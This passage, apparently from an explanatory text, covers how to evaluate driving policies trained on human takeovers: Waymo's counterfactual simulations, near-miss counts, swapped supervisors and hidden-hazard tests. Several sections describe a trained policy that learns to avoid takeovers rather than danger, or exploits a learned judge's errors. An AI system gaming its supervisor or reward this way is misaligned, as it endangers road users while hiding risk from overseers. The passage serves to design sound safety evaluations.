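*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for estimating what a car would have done if nobody had taken over. The paper analyses 6.1 million miles (9.8 million kilometres) that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel.

For each takeover, the researchers gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its recorded sensor data, and simulated the next few seconds without the takeover. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user. An overlap does not prove that there would have been a collision, because the other road user might have reacted. For example, the car may slow for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross,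 and the operator may take over and speed up again. The vehicle behind never brakes in the recording, so in the simulation it drives into the slowing car. When there was an overlap, the researchers ran the simulation again, replacing the other road user's recorded motion with a model of how people brake and swerve, built from data on real collisions and near-collisions. If the car still hit the other road user, they estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

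More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, which implies more than 29,000 takeovers in total. The researchers counted every switch out of automated mode, and most had nothing to do with safety, so the raw number of takeovers would have greatly exaggerated the danger. Another 18 contacts actually happened, one of them in a car without an operator. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle occurred only in simulation, so the actual collisions alone would have given an incomplete picture of the danger.

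Suppose the old policy has 400 takeovers in 10,000 kilometres, and simulation finds 8 collisions after them. After training, there are 100 takeovers over the same distance. If simulation again finds 8 collisions, training has removed only harmless takeovers and the car is as dangerous as before. If it finds 2, the car is probably less dangerous, but if the two policies were equally dangerous, the new one would still have 2 or fewer of the 10 collisions about 5 per cent of the time.

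Schwall and colleagues tested each takeover with the software version that was driving at the time. They note that newer software had benefited from lessons from the same takeovers, so testing it on them could mislead. Similarly, a policy trained on takeovers should be tested on some that were kept out of training. Ren and colleagues did this with their production cars. Their deployed model failed in 29 per cent of the rebuilt scenes, but that figure is not comparable with Waymo's rate of less than 0.1 per cent, partly because Ren and colleagues selected the scenes and the other traffic did not react.

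The results also depend on Waymo's own behaviour models, which produce a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary in how quickly they react. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. Their data allow a rough check. Under supervision, there was about one actual or simulated contact per 130,000 miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have about half a contact in the 65,000 miles they drove with nobody behind the wheel. They had one, when another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind. This is consistent with the simulations, but 65,000 miles is too little driving to reveal a moderate error in them.

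*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the method as a simulated deployment and compares the resulting collision rates with those of human drivers. Waymo considers neither simulation nor road driving sufficient on its own to decide whether a car is ready, and it uses closed-course tests to check the assumptions in its simulations.

### Near misses when nobody took over

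Simulating takeovers does not reveal dangers that the driver missed, unless they ended in a collision. To find the others, engineers have to search the driving that nobody interrupted. They can look for moments when the time to collision fell below a limit such as 1.5 seconds, or when the car had to brake very hard. They also need to measure the gap to the side, because a car passing parked vehicles with 20 centimetres to spare is not closing on them, so its time to collision never becomes short.

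Suppose a car has 50 near misses in 10,000 kilometres before training, and the driver takes over in 40 of them. After training, it has 50 over the same distance, but the driver takes over in only 10. Takeovers during near misses have fallen by 75 per cent, but the car is just as dangerous. Near misses without a takeover have risen from 10 to 40, either because the car now gets into trouble in ways the driver does not notice or because the driver has come to trust it. Engineers should therefore count near misses both with and without takeovers, because counting only those with takeovers would make the car appear to have improved.

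The tool that scores the near misses must be independent of the training signal. Gao and colleagues advise against evaluating a finished policy with the learned judge that supplied its training reward, because training may have exploited the judge's errors. If engineers trained a car to avoid situations where a network predicts a takeover, that network will rate the car's driving as safe even where its predictions are wrong. Direct measurements of distance and speed avoid this problem as long as they were not part of the reward.

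Schwall and colleagues mention that Waymo looks for near misses when it simulates takeovers. No study of training on takeovers seems to have published a search for near misses in uninterrupted driving on real roads before and after training, although any complete log contains the data needed.

### Changing the supervisor

Testing the car with drivers who took no part in training can show whether it has only adapted to the original drivers. The new drivers must also supervise the policy as it was before training, because otherwise the effect of training can't be separated from the effect of their habits.

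Suppose the original drivers took over 10 times per 100 kilometres before training and twice afterwards. If a new group of drivers goes from 12 takeovers to 3, the improvement holds for both groups. If the new group goes from 12 to 11, the car has mostly learned the original drivers' preferences or blind spots. The next step is to simulate what would have happened if the new drivers had not taken over. If the car collides in simulation, the original drivers were missing a danger, but if it doesn't, the new drivers may just be more nervous.

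Drivers who know they are in the improved version may trust it more and take over less. Gao and colleagues recommend matched starting conditions, a random or alternating order of trials, and operators who do not know which policy they are testing. All three are feasible in a test car.

The closest published experiment, in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the supervisor during training rather than during testing. The experienced supervisors had driven in the simulator for at least 20 hours, and the beginners for less than one hour.

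| Method and supervisor | Human share of training steps | Violations in training | Success in tests | Violations per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, beginner | 48% | 166 | 75% | 1.88 |
| HACO, experienced | 31% | 37 | 82% | 1.45 |
| PE-RLHF, beginner | 29% | 35 | 83% | 0.77 |
| PE-RLHF, experienced | 26% | 17 | 85% | 0.47 |

With HACO, beginners drove more of the time, but the car still hit more things, both in training and afterwards. So a high takeover rate during training doesn't show that the supervisor is keeping the car safe. With PE-RLHF, the supervisor's skill mattered less, probably because the rule-based model could replace poor corrections. How people take over also matters. When Li and colleagues asked their supervisor to take over less often and drive for longer each time, HACO's success rate fell from 83 to 40 per cent, though this was again a single run.

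The tests ran without any supervisor, so they measured violations directly and could not show how new drivers would respond to the trained cars.

### Hazards that the supervisor cannot see

The last test needs a simulator because it puts someone in danger on purpose. Engineers train the car under a human supervisor as usual, then add hazards that the supervisor can't see. In one version, the car's sensors can detect the hazard but the supervisor's screen doesn't show it. A car that has learned to avoid danger brakes, while one that has learned only to avoid takeovers has no reason to, because no supervisor ever took over in response to the driving that leads to the collision.

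In the other version, a parked van hides a child from both the supervisor and the sensors until the child steps out 15 metres ahead of the car. If the car needs half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops within about 9 metres from 30 kilometres an hour. From 50 kilometres an hour it would need about 21 metres, so it hits the child at around 32 kilometres an hour. The car can avoid danger here only by slowing down before the child is visible. Engineers can therefore test it by checking its speed as it passes parked vans that hide nobody.

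Such hazards are rare on real roads, so waiting for them to occur at their natural rate wastes simulated driving. Gao and colleagues describe two alternatives. A search program can vary the traffic, the weather or the moment when the child steps out until it finds a failure, or the most likely one. This reveals faults but does not estimate how often they occur. To estimate that rate, engineers can make the hazard more common in the simulator and correct for the change afterwards. If a child steps out from behind one parked van in 10,000, they can simulate 1,000 passes with a child in each. If the car hits the child in 50 of them, the estimated rate is 5 per cent of one in 10,000, or five collisions per million passes. At the natural frequency, they would need about 200,000 passes to expect one collision.

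Both methods depend on how realistic the simulated car and child are, and the rate also depends on the estimate of one child per 10,000 vans. Hu and colleagues came closest to this test when they ran SAGE on simulated routes with hidden pedestrians. But software decides when the expert takes over in SAGE, so their results do not show what a car learns from a person who could not see the pedestrian either.
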